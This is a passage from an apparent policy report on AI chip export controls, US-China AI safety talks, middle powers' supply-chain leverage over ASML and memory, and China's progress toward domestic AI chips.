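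Chatham House thinks American unpredictability gives allies good reason to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states. Spreading it this way would not necessarily hurt AI safety. Chatham House also wants several layers of control, including compute thresholds and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and thinks they will work only if allies adopt them together.

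There is little evidence that American pressure over chip exports has turned allies against safety rules. The Dutch resent the pressure over ASML, yet they joined Pax Silica and signed the Paris safety declaration in the same year. Japan also signed both. An ally can dislike being told what to sell and still want rules for dangerous AI, though it may ask for more in return, such as an exemption for its main exporter.

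### What China proposes instead

Chinese policy treats compute as something for countries to build and share. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for more data centres and "intelligent computing power" worldwide, common technical standards for computing, and help for developing countries to build AI suited to their own conditions, according to Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in June 2026 that China wanted a "non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI (China Daily, 2026). A coalition that sold chips only to countries with approved safety rules would conflict with that principle.

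China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, and safe and ethical AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

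Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years. He also offered regional centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He called for AI to stay under human control and for measures to prevent loss of control, but named no limit on training AI models. He did not mention chips, though he opposed "overstretching" national security in AI, a standard Chinese complaint about American restrictions.

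China's offer competes with Pax Silica. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. VOA reports that when ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, Mao said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" and dividing countries along ideological lines. She added that the two governments were still in contact about their leaders' meeting that week.

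China does not always follow these principles itself. It restricts minerals, and Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that media reports suggest it may also limit foreign access to some Chinese open-source models. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. Those countries would then depend on China much as Lutnick hoped China would depend on the United States.

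### Replies from supporters of controls

Anthropic points out that Chinese leaders wanted self-sufficiency in chips well before October 2022, so lifting the controls would not end the effort. This weakens the claim that Washington caused China's chip programme, but it does not show how much the controls sped it up.

Rivals have also signed arms agreements while restricting trade. The Western allies kept up their COCOM controls on technology for the Soviet bloc when the two superpowers agreed to cap missiles in 1972, and again when they agreed to scrap a whole class of them in 1987. The Cairo Review offers past American talks with China on nuclear testing and proliferation as a hopeful precedent, but that example also helps the other side. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, while American sanctions from 1989 still barred arms sales to China. (Neither has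 ratified it.)

These cases show that trade restrictions do not rule out an agreement. They are a weaker guide to AI because the Soviet Union could build its own missiles, and the missile treaties limited both sides. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, and a strict AI agreement would limit chips too. A cap on AI training would therefore add to a restriction that only China faces, and Chinese negotiators would probably want some relief from the export controls before accepting the cap.

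Supporters of controls also object that the United States would give up leverage without being promised anything in return. The Chinese statements support this objection. The commerce ministry offered dialogue and Xi offered training programmes, but neither offered to limit Chinese AI in exchange for chips. The tariff on H200 sales raises money for the United States but does not improve safety.

A Cairo Review essay suggests a smaller concession. To build confidence during talks, Washington would ease controls on hardware for inference, the running of trained models. It could make each step depend on one by China, such as sharing test results. But inference chips have become more sensitive since 2025, because companies now use trained models to speed up AI research. A concession that seemed modest when the essay appeared could now help a developer train its next model.

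In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a new dialogue on AI with the chip controls still in place, which disproves the broadest claim, that the controls prevent any cooperation on safety. Zhao expects the dialogue to start with incident warnings, AI agents that escape control, and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. He thinks wider cooperation will remain difficult because AI safety is so closely tied to competition over chips and models. The more plausible claim is therefore that the controls obstruct more demanding agreements, which neither government has yet seriously tried to negotiate.

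### What each side would expect to see

Beijing wants the chip controls lifted, so it has reason to blame them for slow progress on cooperation whether or not they are the cause. Official complaints therefore cannot settle whether the controls obstruct cooperation. How governments and companies act after the controls change is better evidence.

| Subject | If chip pressure obstructs agreements | If it does not |
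|---|---|---|
| Safety talks | China suspends or narrows them after new controls, and offers more after Washington eases controls | Talks follow AI incidents and other shared worries, whatever happens to chips |
| Chinese chipmaking | Investment and orders jump after each tightening, and slow when American chips are available | Growth follows state plans, and Beijing discourages American chips even when it can get them |
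| American promises | China accepts only small exchanges that it can stop at once | China accepts commitments lasting several years |
| Allies | Suppliers under the most pressure stay out of American-backed safety rules | They join, while still arguing over exports |

People who want a longer American lead also predict that China will become more willing to accept limits as it falls behind. But Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's collection that Chinese leaders gave the safety of advanced models low priority when their own models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as those models neared the frontier. Lu allows that the change may be opportunistic. AI also became more dangerous over the same period, which may explain it. A clearer test would be whether Chinese leaders stayed interested in safety during a year in which China fell further behind.

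## Whether smaller suppliers can turn a monopoly into influence

The United States and China dominate the argument over AI agreements, but the most advanced AI chips depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. All four are middle powers, states that have enough wealth or industry to influence AI but are not one of the two superpowers. Some people hope that middle powers could use their place in the supply chain to press Washington and Beijing to accept safety rules. A government whose companies make something nobody else sells could withhold it until the buyer agreed to test its models or limit its training runs.

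Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has a plan in which middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips and equipment in return for access to the best American models, and would threaten to supply China instead if Washington refused. If the United States seemed about to dominate the world, they would demand a pause or slowdown in AI development. Forethought admits that such a threat is far outside what governments now consider, and that Washington might refuse to pause. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, had earlier advised middle powers to build their economic and foreign policy around a bottleneck in AI. The former British prime minister Rishi Sunak has called this an "ASML strategy".

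ASML's monopoly is so complete that it is a good test of whether smaller supplier countries can turn a monopoly into influence. If it gave the Dutch government little influence over the United States, countries with weaker chokepoints should expect even less.

### The negotiations over ASML's machines

China has never been allowed to buy EUV machines, so the negotiations of 2022 to 2024 were about the older DUV immersion machines. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American equipment for making advanced chips and urged its allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied in November that Washington could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too".

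President Biden raised the DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit exports of the machines.

In June 2023, the Netherlands issued rules requiring an export licence for ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion models. The rules covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay measures how precisely a machine lines up each new layer of a chip with the one below. Christie wrote at the time, in *US threat gives ASML new headache on China exports*, that ASML now had to look to Washington rather than The Hague to learn what it could sell.

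The rules took effect in September, but the Dutch government gave ASML licences to keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

In October 2023, the United States extended its own export rules to two less advanced ASML models, with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres, when the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. It normally exempts foreign products with little American content, but for these machines it cut the exempt share to zero, so a single American part was enough to require an American licence.

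The Netherlands adopted the same limits in September 2024, and Washington stopped applying its rule to the machines. The Dutch regained the right to issue the export licences, but under limits that Washington had written. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters, Dutch members of parliament had asked what the American rule meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML had struggled to get licences from two governments.

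### What the officials remembered

Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials who had worked on these negotiations, and coded their answers to see which explanations recurred. The interviews supported the view that without American pressure, the Netherlands would not have restricted the machines when it did. The question was whether the Dutch had in turn changed what Washington did.

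There were some signs that the Dutch had turned ASML's monopoly into influence. The October 2022 controls cost American equipment makers sales in China, and Alan Estevez, the official in charge of the controls, called this a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would accept losses too. The Dutch took months to issue their own rules, and ASML made many more sales in the meantime. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, which could tell China that the United States had forced it to act. Officials credited the Dutch with a small but skilled team, close cooperation with ASML and personal attention from Rutte.

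Dylan finds that the Dutch had less influence than it first appears. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two sides had agreed the timetable for the Dutch rules in advance. When American officials discovered how many machines ASML was still shipping, they complained, and the Dutch revoked some of its licences in January 2024. The number of sales had also surprised the Dutch government, so it did not fully control the company that was supposed to give it leverage.

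The United States could also have used the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". Interviewees gave several reasons for not using it, including a fear that allies would remove American parts from their products. The main reason was that the Biden administration wanted allies to cooperate willingly. No former American official mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation.

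The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one negotiation, and from officials recalling their motives two or more years later. Former American officials may not like to admit that a small ally worried them. Dylan published the findings as a preview of a longer paper. There is no sign that the Dutch ever threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so we can't tell from this case how Washington would have responded to such a threat.

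Dylan also counts influence as leverage only if it comes from the risk that a supplier will cut others off. The Dutch had another kind of influence, because the American government valued their goodwill enough to wait about a year before overriding them. This influence lasts only as long as the American government cares about goodwill.

### When a threat would be believable

Dylan sets three conditions for a middle power to have real leverage:

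- The leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies.
- Losing the supply would hurt the leading power more than it hurt the supplier.
- The supplier can withstand retaliation for long enough, including retaliation in other areas such as finance or defence.

A rough formula shows how demanding the last two are. A supplier gains by threatening to stop sales when

qS > (1 − q)(D + R),

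where q is the chance that the other side gives in, S is the value of the concession, D is what the supplier loses by stopping sales, and R is what it loses through retaliation. Suppose S is 20, D is 60 and R is 40. The threat then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 83%. A government that feared an AI catastrophe might value safety rules at 100 instead of 20, and would need a chance of only 50%. The formula leaves out the damage that a threat does to an alliance even when it works.

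The table applies the conditions to a threat against the United States. The Dutch row follows Dylan's account, and the other rows are inferences from market shares and security ties.

| Supplier | Hard to replace? | Would the United States lose more? | Could it withstand retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (EUV machines) | Yes | Probably not, since ASML's business would suffer badly and installed machines would keep running | No |
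| Taiwan (fabrication and packaging) | Yes | Possibly, but TSMC would lose most of its customers | No, because it relies on American military support |
| South Korea (memory) | Yes, until new fabs open in about 2028 | Possibly, while memory is so scarce | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Japan (photoresist and machines) | For months or years | Unclear, and fabs could first use up their stocks | Doubtful, for the same reason |

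Taiwan has the strongest chokepoint but the least freedom to use it, because doing so would antagonize the United States, which it counts on for help against a Chinese attack. South Korea has a better chance of doing more harm than it suffers, because the American memory maker Micron has no spare capacity to replace SK Hynix and Samsung. That advantage will shrink when new fabs open.

The FDPR would help Washington less against such a threat than it did in the Dutch case, because it can stop a foreign company from selling to China but cannot make one sell to the United States. Washington would have to retaliate in other ways. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), it could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security ties, or invoke Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Japan's Noetra project,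 which is developing AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so conditions on chip sales alone could seriously harm it.

Smaller suppliers have even less to bargain with when dealing with China. They already withhold their most advanced products, so they cannot threaten to cut them off. They could offer to resume sales in return for Chinese safety commitments, but the FDPR would let Washington block many of those sales. China would therefore have more reason to negotiate with Washington directly. The Netherlands could still threaten to stop selling or servicing older DUV machines. Carrying out that threat would be expensive, as China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). China might also retaliate. In 2022 its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow"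 Dutch export restrictions.

### What allied law permits

A government also needs legal authority to withhold a product. CSIS found that US allies can generally add chips and chipmaking machines to their own control lists, but sometimes only on particular grounds. Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation lets a member state restrict an unlisted product for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch used this article in June 2023. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

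A European government could perhaps argue that uncontrolled AI threatens public security, especially if the AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon. To withhold machines from American customers, the government would have to argue that American AI posed that threat. A human rights argument would fit AI surveillance better than an accident in a laboratory.

Allies would find it harder to aim restrictions at a particular developer or training run. EU countries have no equivalent of the American Entity List and must use sanctions to target a named company. Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Most allies can restrict an unlisted product based on its intended use only if that use is military or involves such weapons, though CSIS sees a possible exception in the EU. A rule such as "no memory chips for anyone training a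 model above 10^25 FLOP" would therefore probably need new laws in several countries.

Companies can also get around a control that stops at the border. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals to South Korea, whose chipmakers relied on them. Japanese firms responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the FDPR, and it greatly reduced the effect of the controls. ASML could not move production abroad nearly as quickly, but a chemical supplier may be able to.

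New laws would not be enough if governments were unwilling to use them. CSIS points out that the Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking equipment under powers they already had, so legal limits do not fully explain their delay. Taiwan and South Korea already use other laws to keep their firms from passing chip technology to China. A government that badly wanted AI safety terms could probably find a legal basis for some restrictions, but those restrictions would be narrow and open to challenge.

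### Suppliers acting together

The suppliers would be much harder to replace as a group. If South Korea alone withheld memory, an AI company could still buy some from Micron. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all stopped supplying American customers, the United States could not build another leading AI chip for years, so it would have a stronger reason to give in.

Each supplier would still lose its own sales, however. If four suppliers in the earlier example shared the retaliation equally, R would fall from 40 to 10 for each, but the chance of success each needs would fall only from 83% to 78%. Acting together would therefore help mainly by making Washington more likely to give in. Washington could also concentrate its retaliation on one member, or offer it an exemption, and the rest would then have to compensate that member to keep it in the group.

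guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes that allied countries pool their chokepoints in this way, but in exchange for access to frontier AI. Brookings also wants middle powers to work together, and suggests joint purchasing, stockpiles of chips and software that can move between suppliers. These would help countries withstand retaliation. But it advises against using supply positions as pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers should avoid.

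Europe has trouble acting as a group even over ASML. Casteels (2026) explains in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that EU law leaves export controls to national governments, and that Washington prefers to deal with them one at a time. The Dutch cannot speak for Germany, whose companies make ASML's mirrors and lasers.

The dispute over the MATCH Act is testing whether Europeans can act together. The bill, introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines. If they did not, Washington would apply the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to any machine containing even one American part. ASML's finance chief has said that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%.

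The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said in September that he was "pretty confident" of a workable agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Dutch Premier Hopes to Prevent More US Export Curbs on ASML* (2026). His government formally rejected the bill in November. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The French minister said the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

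The ministers did not say what that response would be, and Congress had not passed the bill by early December. If Congress drops the bill, European opposition may be part of the reason. But these governments are defending their right to sell machines to China, which is far easier for them to agree on than withholding machines from the United States. The group also does not include Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

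Washington might object to a wider group of suppliers. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would tell countries they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter seems aimed at China's new AI organisation, but its wording could also cover an independent coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it.

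### The fear of losing access

Middle powers also depend on the United States for AI models, and in June 2026 they saw how quickly it could cut them off. On 12 June, Washington barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

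The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

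The suspension lasted less than three weeks and affected American users too, so it was not an attempt to coerce allies. But it showed that a single order could cut European hospitals, companies and governments off from a model overnight. The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build its own capable models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that it could compete. Röttger preferred contracts that guarantee access in return for data centre investment, backed by credible trade threats.

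The episode gives middle powers a reason to use their chokepoints, but it also gives them a goal other than safety. A government that has just lost a model its companies rely on will probably ask for guaranteed access before it asks for limits on training. The two requests can conflict. If a model proves dangerous, a safety agreement might require its developer to switch it off everywhere, as Anthropic did, and an access guarantee would make that harder. Forethought's most extreme idea is to let allies disable American data centres if Washington breaks a promise of access. It is hard to imagine any American government accepting that.

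### What middle powers have asked for

Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with one another, or hedge by buying from several countries. The United Arab Emirates has aligned with the United States, offering money and energy in return for chips and models. Japan hedges, using American chips and cloud services while developing its own models. Specialising is the strategy that creates chokepoints, and sharing could let countries combine them.

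How much influence smaller suppliers can gain from a monopoly depends on what the superpowers want from AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that if Washington and Beijing come to treat advanced AI mainly as a military technology, other countries will have to choose a patron and prove that they can be trusted with the technology. A supplier that had threatened to cut off its patron would struggle to prove that. If the superpowers mainly want to sell AI, middle powers can buy from both, but then they have less need to make threats.

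Some forms of influence do not require a chokepoint. Franklin (2026) suggests that middle powers require every developer operating in their territory to follow safety rules, so that American and Chinese companies comply to keep their customers. Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. But rules for products sold in Europe might not cover a model that a company used only internally. Franklin also thinks that Europe's disputes with the Trump administration could make European governments more credible to Beijing as partners on AI safety.

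By early December 2026, no supplier state appeared to have publicly asked for AI safety terms in return for chips or machines. The Dutch have used their talks with Washington to protect ASML's sales and their own right to decide on exports. The United States has not asked for safety terms either. Franklin notes that when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, it restricted military use but did not ask for higher safety standards.

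Suppliers might gain more influence by offering cooperation than by threatening to cut off sales. Taiwan and South Korea could open their chip factories to an AI treaty's inspectors in return for trade-secret protection and a say in where the treaty sets its limits on training. They would risk much less retaliation because they would not have to stop any sales. But this would work only once the United States and China wanted a treaty.

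## How long the concentration of chip production will last

A supplier has leverage only while its customers cannot replace what it withholds. China has the strongest reason to replace its foreign suppliers and is building its own chip supply chain, so how long chips remain useful in bargaining depends largely on its progress. Better training methods also weaken the suppliers' leverage, because they let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips.

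### China's progress, step by step

China is furthest behind in lithography. Engineers there finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines, according to a Reuters report that TrendForce summarised in December 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants it to do so by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

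One obstacle to China building its own EUV machines is the light source. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. Another team, led by a former ASML employee, has reached a conversion efficiency of 3.42%, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. ASML took 18 years to go from its first demonstration in 2001 to commercial machines in 2019, according to IO+. China has the advantage of knowing that the method works, but so did Nikon and Canon, which never mastered EUV despite having long dominated lithography, as the South Korean EUV expert Ahn Ki-hyun points out in The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026).

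Without EUV, the Chinese foundry SMIC has to use DUV machines and expose each layer several times. Its best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its new Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay about the same through 2030.

SMIC also has trouble with yield, the share of its chips that work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the yield of a die (a single piece of silicon) is roughly

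Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. In Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%.

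TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) that low yields would make the N+3 process unviable for data centre chips. That now looks too pessimistic, since Huawei uses N+3 for the Ascend 950, though it has had to accept smaller dies.

Memory currently limits Huawei's output more than fabrication does. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

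Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only 240,000 of them will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile will probably run out this year. But the Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028.

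Nvidia's lead over Huawei in chip design is growing. Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei plans to catch up by stacking layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding, but its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser layers in 2028. Huawei can sometimes beat its schedule, though. In September it said its Ascend 960DT would arrive in early 2027, nine months ahead of plan, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

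Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, a measure that accounts for both the number of chips and their speed. If it used only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. In an optimistic scenario where China's HBM production capacity grows 18-fold, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and about as much AI computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

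### A large share of a small supply

Estimates of Chinese suppliers' share of their home AI chip and server markets vary with who is counting and what they include, and some make China look almost self-sufficient. TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*. For high-end AI chips, TrendForce (2026) puts the Chinese share at nearly 90%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) gives a much lower figure.

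Chinese chips are also doing demanding work. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and said the chips were already serving large numbers of users. According to operating data DeepSeek released, each Ascend chip brought in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, compared with 318 yuan for a rival chip it did not name. Many in the industry think the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*.

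If the figures are right, Huawei's Ascend chip brought in 37% as much revenue as Nvidia's B200, although its specifications give it about a fifth of the B200's speed. Running a model depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory, and Huawei is closer to Nvidia on that measure. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes that DeepSeek did not disclose what the chips cost to buy and run. The Ascend could therefore still be good value.

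Training a model on Huawei's Ascend chips is harder than running one on them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software has improved since then, but a developer that can run a finished model on Ascend chips may still be unable to train a frontier model on them.

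Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, but it has only an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power supply from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Colossus 2 has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), so Horinger would have only 13% of its capacity even at the top of the range.

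The gap in electricity use is smaller. Horinger's computing equipment draws up to 170 megawatts, or 18% as much as Colossus 2's, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). China has plenty of power, but its chips do less computation per watt. The world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 used about as much power as Horinger does now, so China is roughly two years behind in the power use of its largest data centre.

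Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market can rise even as the total number of chips sold there falls, if foreign sales collapse. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by about 83% in 2026 and their market share to rise from 45% to 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Suppose both figures count chips, and that China bought 100 chips in 2025, of which 45 were Chinese. In 2026 it would buy about 82 Chinese chips. If those were 90% of the market, foreign sales would fall from 55 chips to nine. China would then buy about 91 chips in total, and they would be weaker on average than those it bought in 2025.

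The market shares also leave out much of the computing power that Chinese developers use, including Nvidia chips bought in earlier years and chips rented abroad. ServerNews reports that IFP expects China's total from all sources to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. About 65% of the 2027 total would still come from American-designed chips.

The comparison with Colossus 2 is also limited because it covers only one site in each country. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger than Horinger. Based on IFP's estimate of the national total, Horinger has less than 2% of the computing power available to China.

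### Which figure matters in a negotiation

The effect of a US threat to stop selling chips to China depends mostly on foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese market. When they have only 10–20% of new sales, a ban takes away very little. The United States could do more damage by cutting off rented and smuggled chips, which IFP estimates together make up more than two-fifths of China's supply.

If Washington offers chips in return for safety commitments, China's total computing power matters more than which brands its companies buy, because China is short of computing power overall. An offer of three million Nvidia H200s, for example, would be valuable. A Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping the export controls calculates that this many chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

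Beijing may not want Nvidia's chips. It resisted imports of the H200 in 2026, then let a small number of companies buy limited quantities. Chinese leaders seem willing to accept a shortage to avoid depending on Nvidia. Memory or chipmaking machines would probably tempt them more, because they would help China's own chipmakers, but supplying these would also end American leverage sooner.

For an agreement with a fixed limit on training, how long China's own chips would take to reach the limit matters more than the market share or the comparison with Nvidia. At 40% of peak speed, Horinger alone could do 10^25 FLOP in about two days and 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, in about six months. Huawei's software would probably keep the chips well below 40%, but even at half that speed, 10^27 FLOP would take only about a year. Withholding foreign chips can therefore keep China behind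 the United States, but it can't keep China under any of the limits in the proposed treaties, so China would have to agree to them.

American willingness to accept limits also depends on how people in Washington interpret these figures. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she asked people there how large a lead the United States would need before it slowed down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans often mistake examples of Chinese strength for the whole picture. A headline about China's 90% market share could easily mislead them in this way, even though the American lead in total computing power remains very large.

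### Whether controls speed up substitution

China's plan for its own chip industry predates the October 2022 export controls, but the controls may have changed how quickly Chinese companies followed it.

American export restrictions have clearly given Chinese companies more reason to buy Chinese chips. Domestic makers took nearly 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), after repeated restrictions had cut off Nvidia's best products. Hindustan Times reports that, because of new American rules, Alibaba now expects to train its Qwen models increasingly on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. According to Epoch AI, this shift could build on itself as developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software and Huawei fixes them, making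 the chips easier for the next developer to use. DeepSeek has now published its own fixes for others to use.

Events in 2026 suggest that Beijing's policy matters at least as much. In December 2025, TrendForce expected Chinese companies to supply about half of China's high-end AI chips in 2026. In January, Washington opened the way for sales of the H200 to China. If a lack of American chips were the main reason for buying Chinese ones, the Chinese share should have grown more slowly after that. Instead, by August TrendForce had raised its forecast to nearly 90%, crediting Beijing's encouragement of domestic chips. Supporters of the controls would predict this. Still, Beijing might have been less wary of American chips if Washington had never restricted them.

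Controls on machines and memory have had the opposite effect from controls on finished chips, because they limit how much Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to them. Chinese firms have moved quickly where they can still buy equipment. Export controls mostly don't cover the machines that bond one chip directly onto another, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI warns that this signal is noisy, but it fits Huawei's decision to rely on stacking chips, which requires those machines, while the company waits for better lithography.

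Banning exports of finished chips to China gives Huawei customers, while withholding chipmaking machines and memory limits what Huawei can sell them. In theory, the United States could slow China's shift to domestic chips most by selling it finished chips while withholding the means to make them. That would work only if the Chinese government let its companies buy the chips freely, and in 2026 it restricted their purchases.

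Japan's 2019 restrictions on chip chemicals are an earlier case of controls that led a buyer to seek other suppliers. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, describes how South Korea responded by building up its own producers to end its dependence on Japan. Liu does not say how much of the Japanese supply the new producers replaced. The case shows that even a licence requirement, short of a ban, can weaken a supplier's hold on a customer.

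EUV machines are far harder to replace than chemicals. A new chemical mainly has to be pure enough to pass a fab's tests, while the maker of a new EUV machine would have to match ASML's light source, Zeiss's mirrors and the practical skill of ASML's engineers. South Korea could buy equipment and expertise from the rest of the world, while China faces controls from several countries at once. ASML cannot quietly open a factory in China, as the Japanese chemical firms did in South Korea, because Dutch and American rules would both apply. But China has more money and a larger home market than South Korea had, and its government is prepared to wait.

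The South Korean case is a better guide to advanced packaging. Chinese firms such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import most of the tools they need.

### When the same ability needs fewer chips

Better training methods would make China's existing chips more useful even if it never made another. If the compute required for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take

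C / r^t

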